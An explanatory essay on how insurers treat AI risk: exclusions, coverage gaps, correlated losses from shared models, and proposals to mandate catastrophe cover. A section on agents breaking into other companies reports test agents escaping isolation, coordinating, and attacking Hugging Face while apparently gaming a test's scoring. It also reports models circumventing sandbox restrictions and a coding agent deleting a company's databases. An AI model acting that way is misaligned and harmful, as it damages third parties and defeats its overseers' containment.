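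The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. Criminals used the AI and Arup was their victim, though AI Central also lists this as a case of AI creating liability for the company that used it. An AI exclusion in Arup's general liability policy would not have affected the loss, but one in a crime or cyber policy might have.

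The broker Gallagher found that American lawsuits involving AI rose by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025, Carrier Management reports. They rose by 137 per cent in the last year alone, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the total increase. Gallagher's figures come from Testudo, which has an interest in alarming customers, but others could check the figures against public court filings.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, says most of these cases involve intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or statements to investors. She expects some of the first court fights over AI exclusions to arise under directors-and-officers and errors-and-omissions policies. So the lawsuits explain Berkley's exclusion better than CG 40 47, which mostly removes coverage for physical harm.

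It is less clear how much insurers have paid. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. But Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, telling investors in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Both could be right, because many losses never become claims and the losses themselves may be rare. If each professional had 50 customers and only one customer in 225 had suffered an AI loss, about a fifth of the professionals would still know of one.

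None of these cases alone would trouble a large insurer. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, about four times what Wolf River wants. Insurers worry more that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, and a long list of ordinary lawsuits doesn't show whether that could happen.

### Marsh's letter and the gaps between policies

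In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that increases uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposes AI exclusions. Marsh is the largest insurance broker in the world, so insurers that impose them could lose a lot of business.

Studer's main argument to investors was that AI often just changes an existing risk, and that nobody will be able to separate its contribution from everything else that led to a loss. When the invented plumber sues, for example, the manager and the manager's insurer could argue about whether the chatbot caused the damage or a careless employee did by failing to correct it. Studer also thinks that some AI risks expose gaps in existing policies and that some may be entirely new. In his letter, he accepts that agents acting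 on their own create "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers, insurers and clients must work out together.

Marsh has an interest in opposing exclusions, because its clients want broad cover and it would have to explain to them why a claim failed. But brokers also earn money when clients buy additional policies, so Marsh could have welcomed exclusions as a source of new sales. This makes its objection a little more credible.

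RAND, an American research organisation, also found that AI losses don't fit neatly into existing kinds of insurance, which leaves room for disputes about which policy covers them. Its 2026 report, quoted in the Wall Street Journal, describes a "mismatch" between how fast companies adopt AI and the fragmented market for insuring it, especially in the United States.

While general liability insurers were adding exclusions for AI, leading cyber insurers were adding wording that expressly covers it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Some cyber policies set a lower limit, called a sublimit, for AI losses, so a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 available for an AI claim.

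Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the working databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. There was no attacker, and the agent used a valid access credential that carried too many permissions. A cyber policy that pays only for unauthorised access might therefore pay nothing, while a general liability policy covers harm to others, so it wouldn't pay to restore PocketOS's own data. But Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption when a system involving AI fails.

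Insurers can also refuse AI claims under policies that have no AI exclusion. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* gives the example of an insurer arguing that harm from a system was not an "occurrence" because the company deployed the system on purpose. An insurer might also cite an old exclusion for professional services. According to Bloomberg Law, policyholders should worry more about such older clauses for now, because fewer policies contain AI exclusions.

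The same problem appears in health care. If a doctor reads a false note from an AI transcription tool and misses the mistake, professional liability insurance should cover the claim as ordinary malpractice. If the note fills in a prescription automatically and nobody reads it, the insurer can more easily argue that no professional service took place. A hospital that removes the human check could therefore lose some of its cover and not find out until after a patient dies.

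### How far courts will enforce the exclusions

American courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. Policyholder Pulse sets out several ways in which this could help a company with an AI exclusion. (The lawyers who make these arguments usually want policyholders to win, so they may be optimistic.)

The most practical one concerns lawsuits that only partly involve AI. If any part of a lawsuit could fall within the cover, the insurer generally has to defend all of it. Suppose the plumber also says that one of the property manager's employees repeated the lie at a trade meeting without relying on the chatbot, and that this caused half of the $300,000 loss. The insurer might then have to pay the $100,000 in legal costs and $150,000 in damages. The manager would owe the other $150,000, so the exclusion would have saved the insurer less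 than half of the $400,000 total.

Courts also dislike exclusions that leave a policy covering almost nothing. Independent Agent cites a Bain & Company report that 95 per cent of American companies use generative AI. If a company's policy excluded every claim with some connection to AI, the company could argue that the coverage it had bought was close to worthless. The argument is strongest for a technology company whose whole business is AI. A very broad exclusion might therefore protect an insurer less than a narrow one, because a court would have more reasons to reject it.

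An exclusion added in 2026 may make older policies more expensive for the insurer. Many general liability policies pay for harm that happened while they were in force, no matter when the victim sues. A company could point to the new exclusion as evidence that its 2023 policy, which has no such clause, covered AI. Courts have sometimes accepted that kind of argument.

McMullin said in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret these exclusions. Until one does, neither the property manager nor its insurer can be sure what the policy covers, and the premium partly reflects a guess about how courts will rule.

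### What an exclusion does for safety

An exclusion can make a company more careful. After a blanket exclusion, a solvent property manager in the opening example would save an expected $90,000 a year by switching from agent B to agent A, so the moral hazard disappears. But the manager still doesn't know which agent is safer. If the manager can't pay for the damage from an explosion, the neighbour receives less compensation than before the exclusion.

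In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, CSIS, a research institute in Washington, raises concerns about what is lost when insurers withdraw. It argues that insurance at its best rewards good governance with lower premiums and turns useful precautions into cheap industry standards. Silent cover does less of this today than AI insurance could in the future, so excluding AI first removes compensation for losses, and only later, if at all, removes incentives to prevent them.

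Customers learn very little from a blanket exclusion. When an insurer adds the same form to every policy, or adopts it automatically as AIG does, careful and careless companies get the same clause. Customers could learn more if the insurer examined each company first. Suppose half of its policyholders are careless, and it excludes AI for 90 per cent of those and for 10 per cent of the careful ones. Nine out of ten companies with the exclusion would then be careless. A customer who knew about the exclusion would have good reason to ask questions, but one who saw only the policy's limit wouldn't know about it.

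An exclusion that a company can buy back is more promising. The insurer could attach CG 40 47 to every property manager's policy and offer to remove it after testing the agent, for $14,000 a year with agent A or $140,000 with agent B (the premiums from the opening example). Unlike silent cover, this would give managers a reason to find out which agents get low premiums, and agent A's developer could then advertise its agent's low premium.

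Whether this happens depends on what insurers ask for in return for removing the exclusion. If they charge only a flat fee, they learn nothing about the agent. Haynes Boone tells policyholders that AI exclusions may be negotiable, but a company that pays millions in premiums can probably negotiate one away whether or not its AI is safe. Small contractors may be unable to buy replacement cover at all. Trades Coverage found no state-approved policy that replaces the AI cover they are losing. By contrast, Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO excluded cyber risks from its standard forms.

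An insurer could also tie an exclusion to a company's conduct. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who is on a White House task force on AI, has suggested something like this for the voluntary agreement on internal controls that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use that report to deny cover to the company's directors. This would give directors a personal reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing it down. An insurer could weaken the incentive to discourage reports by refusing to pay only when directors had received a report and done nothing about it for, say, 60 days.

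## Where AI risk stops being insurable

Some insurers exclude AI only because they don't yet know what it will cost them, and they may cover it once they have seen more claims. But some AI losses could be too large, or hit too many customers at once, for any insurer to pay. A common way to tell these two cases apart is to use the nine criteria that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner published in 1982 and returned to in *Large Risks and Limits of Insurability* (1985).

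### Nine criteria and four kinds of loss

Five of Berliner's criteria describe the losses. They should happen at random, and often enough for the insurer to estimate their frequency. The average loss should be moderate, and the insurer should be able to survive the largest one. Customers also shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two criteria describe the market. The premium and the coverage limit both have to suit the insurer and the customer. The last two criteria are that the cover must be legal and fit with public policy.

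Jia and colleagues rated generative AI on all nine criteria. The worst ratings were all among the first five, and the biggest problems were the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how little insurers can verify. They call their ratings subjective, and they give generative AI a single set, although the losses it can cause range from a wrong refund to a failure across a whole health system. The table therefore applies the criteria separately to four kinds of loss. Its entries are rough judgements, not findings by Jia and colleagues.

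| Criterion | Routine model errors | One large accident | Fault in a widely used model | Catastrophe that destroys insurers or societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Mostly | Yes | No, many customers lose at once | Unknown |
| Survivable maximum | Yes | Yes, with a limit | Only with low limits | No |
| Moderate average loss | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enough losses to count | Yes | No | No | No |
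| Insurer well informed | Yes, after testing | Partly | Rarely, as the model provider knows more | No, and developers may not know either |
| Premium suits both sides | Yes | Usually | Doubtful | No |
| Useful limit | Yes | Often | Rarely | No |
| Fits public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as nobody could keep the promise |
| Legal | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but liability is unclear | Of little importance |

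Routine errors pass nearly every test of insurability, so Munich Re can guarantee a fraud filter. Insurers also cover single large accidents, even though these fail two of the tests. According to Trout, airlines and nuclear operators can buy policies with limits in the low billions of dollars. The limit keeps the largest loss small enough for the insurer to survive, and an insurer with many such customers can spread the losses across them.

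At the other extreme, Trout describes literally existential risks as obviously uninsurable in the commercial market. Commercial insurance also fails for disasters well short of extinction. An insurer with $5 billion in assets could sell a policy that promises $1 trillion, collect premiums until a disaster happens, and then go bankrupt. Because it could lose no more than $5 billion, the insurer itself would be judgment-proof and would have little reason to charge for, or even study, the other $995 billion.

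### How a shared model turns many policies into one

A fault in a widely used model is the most interesting of the four cases, because each policy may look perfectly insurable by itself. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with limits of $10 million. Each policyholder has a 1 per cent chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. On average ten of them have one, so claims average $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical year is from the average) is:

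$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million

Now suppose all 1,000 policyholders depend on one AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for all of them at once. Average annual claims are still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so the standard deviation is $995 million.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let σ be the standard deviation of the claims on one policy, and let ρ be the correlation between any two policies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of total claims is the sum of n variances of σ² each, plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

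Var(total claims) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In this example σ is about $1 million and n is 1,000. The last column shows how many independent policies would spread the risk equally well, which is n divided by the term in square brackets.

| Correlation ρ | If one policyholder has a loss, chance that a given other one does | Standard deviation of total claims | Equivalent number of independent policies |
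|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $31 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2% | $104 million | 91 |
| 0.1 | 11% | $316 million | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | $995 million | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in claims data, yet it more than triples the standard deviation. If losses were independent, selling 100,000 policies would reduce the standard deviation to about 3 per cent of average claims, but with a correlation of 0.01 it never falls below about 100 per cent, however many policies the insurer sells.

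Correlation also raises the price. Trout explains that European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable risks with 99.5 per cent confidence. If losses are independent, the insurer must be able to pay 19 claims, or $190 million. If all policyholders depend on one model, it must be able to pay $10 billion. Suppose investors want an extra 8 per cent a year on the money the insurer holds beyond its average claims. Each policyholder then pays about $107,000 a year in the first case and about $892,000 in the second. The cover pays out an average of $100,000 a year per policyholder either way.

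When losses are correlated, halving the model's chance of failure would lower the premium by about $46,000 per policy, provided the insurer still held enough to pay everyone. The premium would fall by $52,000 if losses were independent, so correlation needn't shrink the discount for safer models much. But few companies will pay $892,000 for a policy that pays out $100,000 on average, and a company without a policy gets no discount.

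If the model had a 0.4 per cent chance of failing everywhere, the failure would fall outside the 99.5 per cent rule, and an insurer that did only what the rule required might hold no capital for it. World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability* describes a similar concern that the Geneva Association raised after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The association urged insurers to consider the possible maximum loss as well as the probable one, and said the usual cut-off points were often arbitrary.

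An insurer can spread its policies over several models, but there aren't many to choose from. If it divided the 1,000 policies equally among three models that fail independently, the standard deviation would fall only from $995 million to $574 million. The worst likely loss would drop to $3.3 billion, but a loss of at least that size would become three times as likely. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, since developers train them on much of the same data and copy each other's methods.

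### How much cover exists

The largest limits on sale for AI are small next to these sums. Munich Re offers up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told the Wall Street Journal (in the article republished by Hindustan Times) that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer of the broker Marsh also sees "too little capacity in every aspect of the risk", though he said this is changing. Both men would benefit if insurers offered more cover.

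Trout takes $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a company in any industry would have to combine several very large policies to reach it. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion. They have promised far more than that in coverage, perhaps $30 trillion to $45 trillion by his rough estimate, because they never expect everyone to claim at once.

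The $10 billion loss in the example is less than 1 per cent of American insurers' surplus. The industry could pay it if reinsurance had spread the risk widely beforehand, but many insurers would be ruined if they had to pay it alone. A $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all of the surplus, which insurers also need for claims from hurricanes, house fires and car crashes.

Price becomes a problem well before insurers run out of capital. Cyber insurance premiums usually range from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the policy limit. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that if a law required frontier developers to insure catastrophic risks, a few specialist insurers would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail for cover much above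 $500 million.

Insurers could charge 10 per cent of the limit even if they thought the chance of disaster was much lower. In the example above, the policies that all depended on one model cost 8.9 per cent of the limit, although the chance of a loss was 1 per cent. The rest paid for idle capital, so a customer could learn little about a developer's safety from such a premium.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

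In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, working with the broker Aon, had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the lawsuits it faced.

OpenAI was therefore considering self-insurance, or setting aside its own money for future claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put the investor funds OpenAI could draw on at roughly $60 billion. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. EconoFact noted that it was unclear at the time how much of the settlement Anthropic would pay directly.

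A year later, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its insurance had not fully covered the settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also disclosed that directors and officers cover was becoming more expensive and that it had some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others with no maximum. The settlement is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because it concerned how Anthropic obtained books, not anything a model did. But it shows that a frontier developer's liabilities can exceed its insurance even without a disaster.

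Anthropic also warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The cyber chief of the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). The warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies list nearly every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Still, it matches what brokers and sellers of AI insurance have been saying.

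Self-insurance can keep a rich developer careful, because the developer pays for its own accidents. But no outsider examines the company, sets a price or refuses cover, so customers learn nothing about its safety. The money may also be least available when the developer needs it most. Trout thought in 2025 that Anthropic might meet a sudden $20 billion liability by raising more capital, provided its investors weren't frightened off. Bloomberg Law reports that investors have since ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic is selling, but demand might be weaker just after a $20 billion accident.

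Some insurers do sell specialist policies to the major AI companies, which use them to reassure regulators and investors. As the Wall Street Journal points out, even a small policy proves that an outsider has assessed the risk and accepted some of it. But an insurer that can lose only $50 million has no financial reason to investigate how the developer might cause $50 billion of harm.

### When agents broke into other companies' systems

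Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

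On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

No insurer appears to have said publicly that it received a claim from any of these breaches, or how it would treat one. The analysis below therefore relies on the usual terms of each kind of policy.

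Hugging Face's own cyber insurance is the policy most likely to pay, because an intruder entered its systems. Most such policies would cover the investigation and repairs whether the intruder was a person or a program, unless the insurer had added an AI exclusion. An insurer that has paid can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, so Hugging Face's insurer could then have sued OpenAI.

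OpenAI's policies fit the event less well. General liability insurance usually doesn't count data as property. Technology errors and omissions insurance probably wouldn't apply either, because the agents were running in an internal test, not serving customers. The liability section of a cyber policy might pay, since some insurers cover harm that spreads from the policyholder's network to another's. If shareholders sued over how the company supervised the test, the claim would fall under directors and officers cover.

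A specialist AI policy wouldn't necessarily do better. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, which would probably exclude an unreleased model being tested. Others exclude systems whose behaviour the policyholder can't explain. One defines AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", and an insurer might argue that nobody at OpenAI had set the objective of breaking into Hugging Face.

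Liability insurers usually refuse to pay for harm that the policyholder expected or intended. The agents broke in on purpose, but an agent isn't the policyholder or an employee, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted them to attack a real company. From OpenAI's point of view, the first attack was probably an accident. A developer would find it harder to call the next one an accident. Anthropic states in its prospectus that models have been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a closed environment meant to contain a model). An insurer could cite that statement as proof that a developer expected a breakout.

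The developer's answers on its insurance application might also put its coverage at risk. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, discusses how a company's answers about its governance can become warranties that an insurer later uses to deny a claim. If a developer had written that it isolates its agents during tests, an insurer might cite 70,000 messages between them as evidence that the answer was false.

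Coverage can also depend on timing. Halbreich points out that directors-and-officers and errors-and-omissions policies normally cover claims made during the policy period, sometimes only for conduct after a set date. When a company changes owners, one policy often covers conduct before the merger and another covers conduct after it, so a claim about misconduct that continued through the merger may be covered by neither. A model flaw that keeps causing harm after the developer is sold could easily lead to such a claim.

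Liability was simpler in this case than in the gas-leak example because OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and was responsible for containing them. There was no property manager or separate model provider to blame. Hugging Face would still have had to prove its losses and, under a negligence rule, show that OpenAI had taken too little care. It also had to know whom to sue. If OpenAI had never traced the attack to its own agents, Hugging Face's insurer might have recorded it as an ordinary hack. Companies like Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, would then have paid for the damage through their cyber premiums.

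The attack also illustrates correlation. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of misbehaving, about 12 would have joined in. About 700 did, after agents had been exchanging messages. An underwriter who had tested one agent alone would have learned little about how 1,200 would behave together.

### Catastrophes that insurers foresaw and ones they didn't

Insurers have priced rare disasters before, with mixed success. Trout examined their record in four fields and concluded that they price known unknowns fairly well. These are dangers that insurers recognise but can't measure precisely, such as a meltdown at a nuclear plant. He also concluded that unknown unknowns, which are dangers insurers haven't thought of, have led to ruinous losses and sudden withdrawals of cover.

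| Field | What insurers had planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Large attacks, with low limits and many exclusions | Insured losses of $60 million from WannaCry and $3 billion from NotPetya (both 2017), and $0.4–1.5 billion from the CrowdStrike failure (2024); prices stayed fairly stable after each |
| Pandemics, life insurance | Extra deaths, using data from past epidemics | Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 |
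| Pandemics, business interruption | Short closures, not long lockdowns | Heavy losses, and courts rejected some exclusions that insurers had relied on |
| Nuclear power | Serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation | Later evidence supported this estimate over the government's much lower one, and the business stayed profitable |
| Terrorism | Almost nothing; most commercial policies included it free | $32.5 billion of insured losses on 11 September 2001, out of about $80 billion in damage |

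(Trout gives no dollar totals for pandemics or nuclear accidents.)

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism or sharply raised the price of covering it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Companies have since built models of terrorist attacks. Underwriters don't trust these models much but consider them better than nothing.

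The CrowdStrike failure is the closest of these events to a fault in a widely used AI model, because one supplier's error disrupted many businesses at once. Insurers absorbed the losses easily, which shows that a shared cause is not always ruinous, but the bill was small partly because cyber insurers had kept their limits low. Estimates for a catastrophic cyber event are much higher. One from 2023 put the worst insured loss in 250 years at $30 billion for the United States alone, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Nobody has tested whether insurers have priced this risk correctly.

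The same problem affects the nuclear example. Policy limits protect insurers from the worst accidents, and American Nuclear Insurers has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. When an insurer pays only the first part of a loss, its premium depends on how often accidents happen and hardly at all on how bad the worst ones are. So these successes show that insurers can price the first part of a catastrophic loss, but they are much weaker evidence that insurers could price the rest.

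Risks are also easier to sort into known and unknown after the event. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they hadn't imagined an attack as large as September 11. Life insurers had planned for pandemics, which other parts of the industry had overlooked. Whether a risk counts as known therefore depends on how precisely someone has described it and which insurers are asked.

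AI catastrophes are a known risk only in the loose sense that Anthropic's prospectus mentions them. Life insurers had records of past epidemics, and nuclear insurers had engineers who understood how a reactor fails, but nobody has the equivalent for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. The Hugging Face attack may help a little, because underwriters can now ask applicants whether agents in a test could organise an attack on a third party. Few would have thought to ask this before July 2026.

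Trout says that merely naming a danger can help. In the late 1990s, people feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Insurers excluded the losses and pressed their customers to repair their software. But those customers knew what the fault was, where to look for it and when it would take effect. A developer whose insurer tells it to prevent an AI catastrophe does not get this information.

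### The harms with the weakest price

An insurer never pays more than the policy limit, so it gains nothing from preventing the part of a loss above that limit. If a disaster would cause a loss L larger than the limit M, the premium can reflect at most M/L of the harm that safety work prevents.

Suppose a developer has a $300 million policy, the higher figure reported for OpenAI, and its insurer gives full credit for every improvement in safety. The developer can choose a project that reduces routine errors, one that halves the chance of a fault in its widely used model, or one that halves the chance of a global catastrophe.

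| Project | Change | Expected harm prevented per year | Largest fall in premium | Premium saved per dollar of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer routine errors | Small losses fall from $5 million to $3 million a year | $2 million | $2 million | $1 |
| Safer widely used model | Chance of a $10 billion loss falls from 1% to 0.5% | $50 million | $1.5 million | 3 cents |
| Less risk of global catastrophe | Chance of a $10 trillion loss falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | $5 billion | $150,000 | 0.003 cents |

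The last project prevents 2,500 times as much expected harm as the first, but saves less than a tenth as much in premiums. Even that saving is optimistic, because preventing a harm that the policy excludes doesn't lower the premium at all. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are some of the most likely forms of such a catastrophe.

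The developer's own assets give it a much stronger incentive. If it had $100 billion to lose, and courts still worked and held it liable, halving the chance of catastrophe would save it an expected $50 million a year. But customers can't see whether it responds to that incentive, and no insurer is checking on their behalf.

These catastrophes are a main concern of long-term alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, even when they become much more capable. Insurance may still reward some of this research. If smaller catastrophes and existential ones are correlated, Trout expects work that prevents the smaller ones to also reduce existential risk. A technique that stops agents from trying to leave a sandbox could prevent both a $10 million break-in and a far worse one, and an insurer would pay for it to prevent the $10 million loss.

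But a developer can often prevent the break-in more cheaply. After the Hugging Face attack, an underwriter could reasonably offer a discount for stronger barriers between test agents and the internet, which an inspector can check in an afternoon. Finding out why 700 agents joined the attack, and training future models not to do the same, might take years. An insurer that renews its policy every year and can lose at most $300 million has little reason to pay for that work when the barriers appear to be working.

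## Proposals to insure catastrophic AI risk

A frontier developer that wanted $2 billion of catastrophe cover would struggle to find a seller. Trout expects much smaller policies to cost 6 to 10 per cent of their limit a year, and even at that rate the developer would pay $120 million to $200 million annually. Several scholars therefore want the law to make developers buy cover, make insurers sell it, or have the government provide it.

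### Why developers don't buy and insurers don't sell

If a developer bought catastrophe insurance voluntarily, its rivals could spend the same money on computing power. The developers that most need an outside estimate of their risk are also the least likely to ask for one. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes this as a winner's curse. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and five developers' estimates range from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. The developer with the lowest estimate will probably spend the least on precautions and release its models first, so it may well lead the market. If insurance were compulsory, its premium would be based on an insurer's estimate instead of its own.

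Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and waiting to see what claims come in. They can't do this with a catastrophe, because the first claim might ruin them. Trout points out that no insurer covered nuclear plants in the industry's early days, and that affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of September 2001. In both cases, insurers didn't put much work into modelling the risk until the government pushed them into the market.

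### How nuclear and terrorism insurance work

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the precedent that AI proposals cite most. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of money for the victims of a nuclear accident:

1. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, under a policy that the plant's operator bought in advance.
2. The whole nuclear industry pays roughly the next $13 billion. Operators contribute only after an accident has used up the first layer.
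3. The government deals with anything above that.

The third layer has no fixed sum set aside. The Act caps what operators owe and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for the rest.

Suppose an accident costs $5 billion. Insurers pay $500 million, and about 95 reactors share the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million each. The operator that caused the accident pays the same share per reactor as everyone else, so this second layer gives operators little financial incentive to be careful themselves, though it does give them a reason to worry about safety at the country's worst-run plant.

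After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners formed a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It mainly covers their own losses, such as a damaged reactor or the cost of replacement electricity, rather than claims by neighbours. Members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a utility's two top executives once ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the unusual step of showing those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

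The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 instead shares losses between insurers and the government. Insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism, though businesses may decline it. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer first pays losses worth up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. For an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims, the first part is $200 million. The government pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer pays $300 million in all. (The government pays only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and the programme stops at $100 billion a year.)

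The government charges nothing for this in advance, but after an attack it recovers some of the money through a surcharge on business insurance. The Act therefore keeps terrorism cover available, but the owner of a well-guarded building gets no discount on the government's share of the risk.

Trout and colleagues propose similar layers for AI, with private companies paying first and the government paying for losses above a certain amount. In return, the government could ask developers for measures such as better risk management. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer systems.

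In an AI version, far fewer companies would share the second layer. If five frontier developers split $13 billion equally, each would owe $2.6 billion after a rival's accident. That would give them a much stronger reason to monitor each other, but it could also bankrupt a smaller developer that had done nothing wrong.

### A narrow mandate and a broad one

Trout would require only the few developers at the very frontier to carry insurance for catastrophes that lawmakers name, with a coverage limit of about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological or nuclear harm, or damage from large numbers of AI agents interacting. The insurer would need a strong financial rating.

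It also could not be a pure captive, which is owned by the company it insures and covers nobody else. Large technology companies already have captives. If Alphabet paid a $150 million premium to its own captive, the money would stay within the group, and the people judging Alphabet's safety would work for Alphabet.

Trout wants lawmakers to use incentives and the threat of a worse alternative to get developers to form a mutual insurer. The mutual would return any surplus to the developers and could borrow their engineers to examine each other's systems. If the developers failed to agree on a mutual, the state would set up a joint underwriting association, a pool through which insurers must share a risk that none of them wants to take on alone. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents. The law could also require the insurer to search regularly for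 new threats, as he says the terrorism programme does.

If five developers shared a mutual insurer's losses equally, one member's $2 billion accident would cost the other four $1.6 billion, so members would have good reason to inspect each other closely. But five members are too few to spread the risk well, especially if they build similar models that fail in similar ways, so the mutual would probably need reinsurance.

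A $2 billion limit would reward safety work more than the $300 million policy in the previous section, but still too little. A developer that halved the chance of a $10 billion failure, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, would save up to $10 million a year in premiums instead of $1.5 million, or up to 20 cents for each dollar of expected harm prevented. If it halved the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, it would save only $1 million a year, although expected harm would fall by $5 billion.

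Trout thinks a broad, shallow mandate would achieve little compared with this plan. Many developers and their business customers would have to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but insurers could exclude catastrophes. He expects several specialist insurers to compete for this business, keeping prices low to win customers and collect data on claims, and putting only modest effort into assessing risk in advance. The largest developers would use their captives. He sees one benefit: insurers would move AI out of ordinary policies faster, so businesses would know what their insurance covered.

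He prefers the narrow mandate partly because he thinks market pressure already deals with smaller failures that hurt customers, a view questioned in earlier sections. The narrow mandate wouldn't reward agent A's developer, whose product misses fewer gas leaks than its rival's. The broad one might at least compensate the burned neighbour, but it wouldn't reward agent A's developer either if insurers set premiums for both agents by their developers' revenue.

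Both mandates depend on who is legally responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the developer alone should be liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a cap, even if it was not careless. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to set aside money for the same accident under several companies' policies. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful. Trout also argues that because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, combining compulsory insurance with a liability cap well above a developer's assets would still expose the developer to more of the cost than it faces now.

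### Damages for near misses

Insurance cannot cover a loss that would destroy the insurer or the courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes charging for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. His plan combines strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages, which a court awards on top of victims' compensation.

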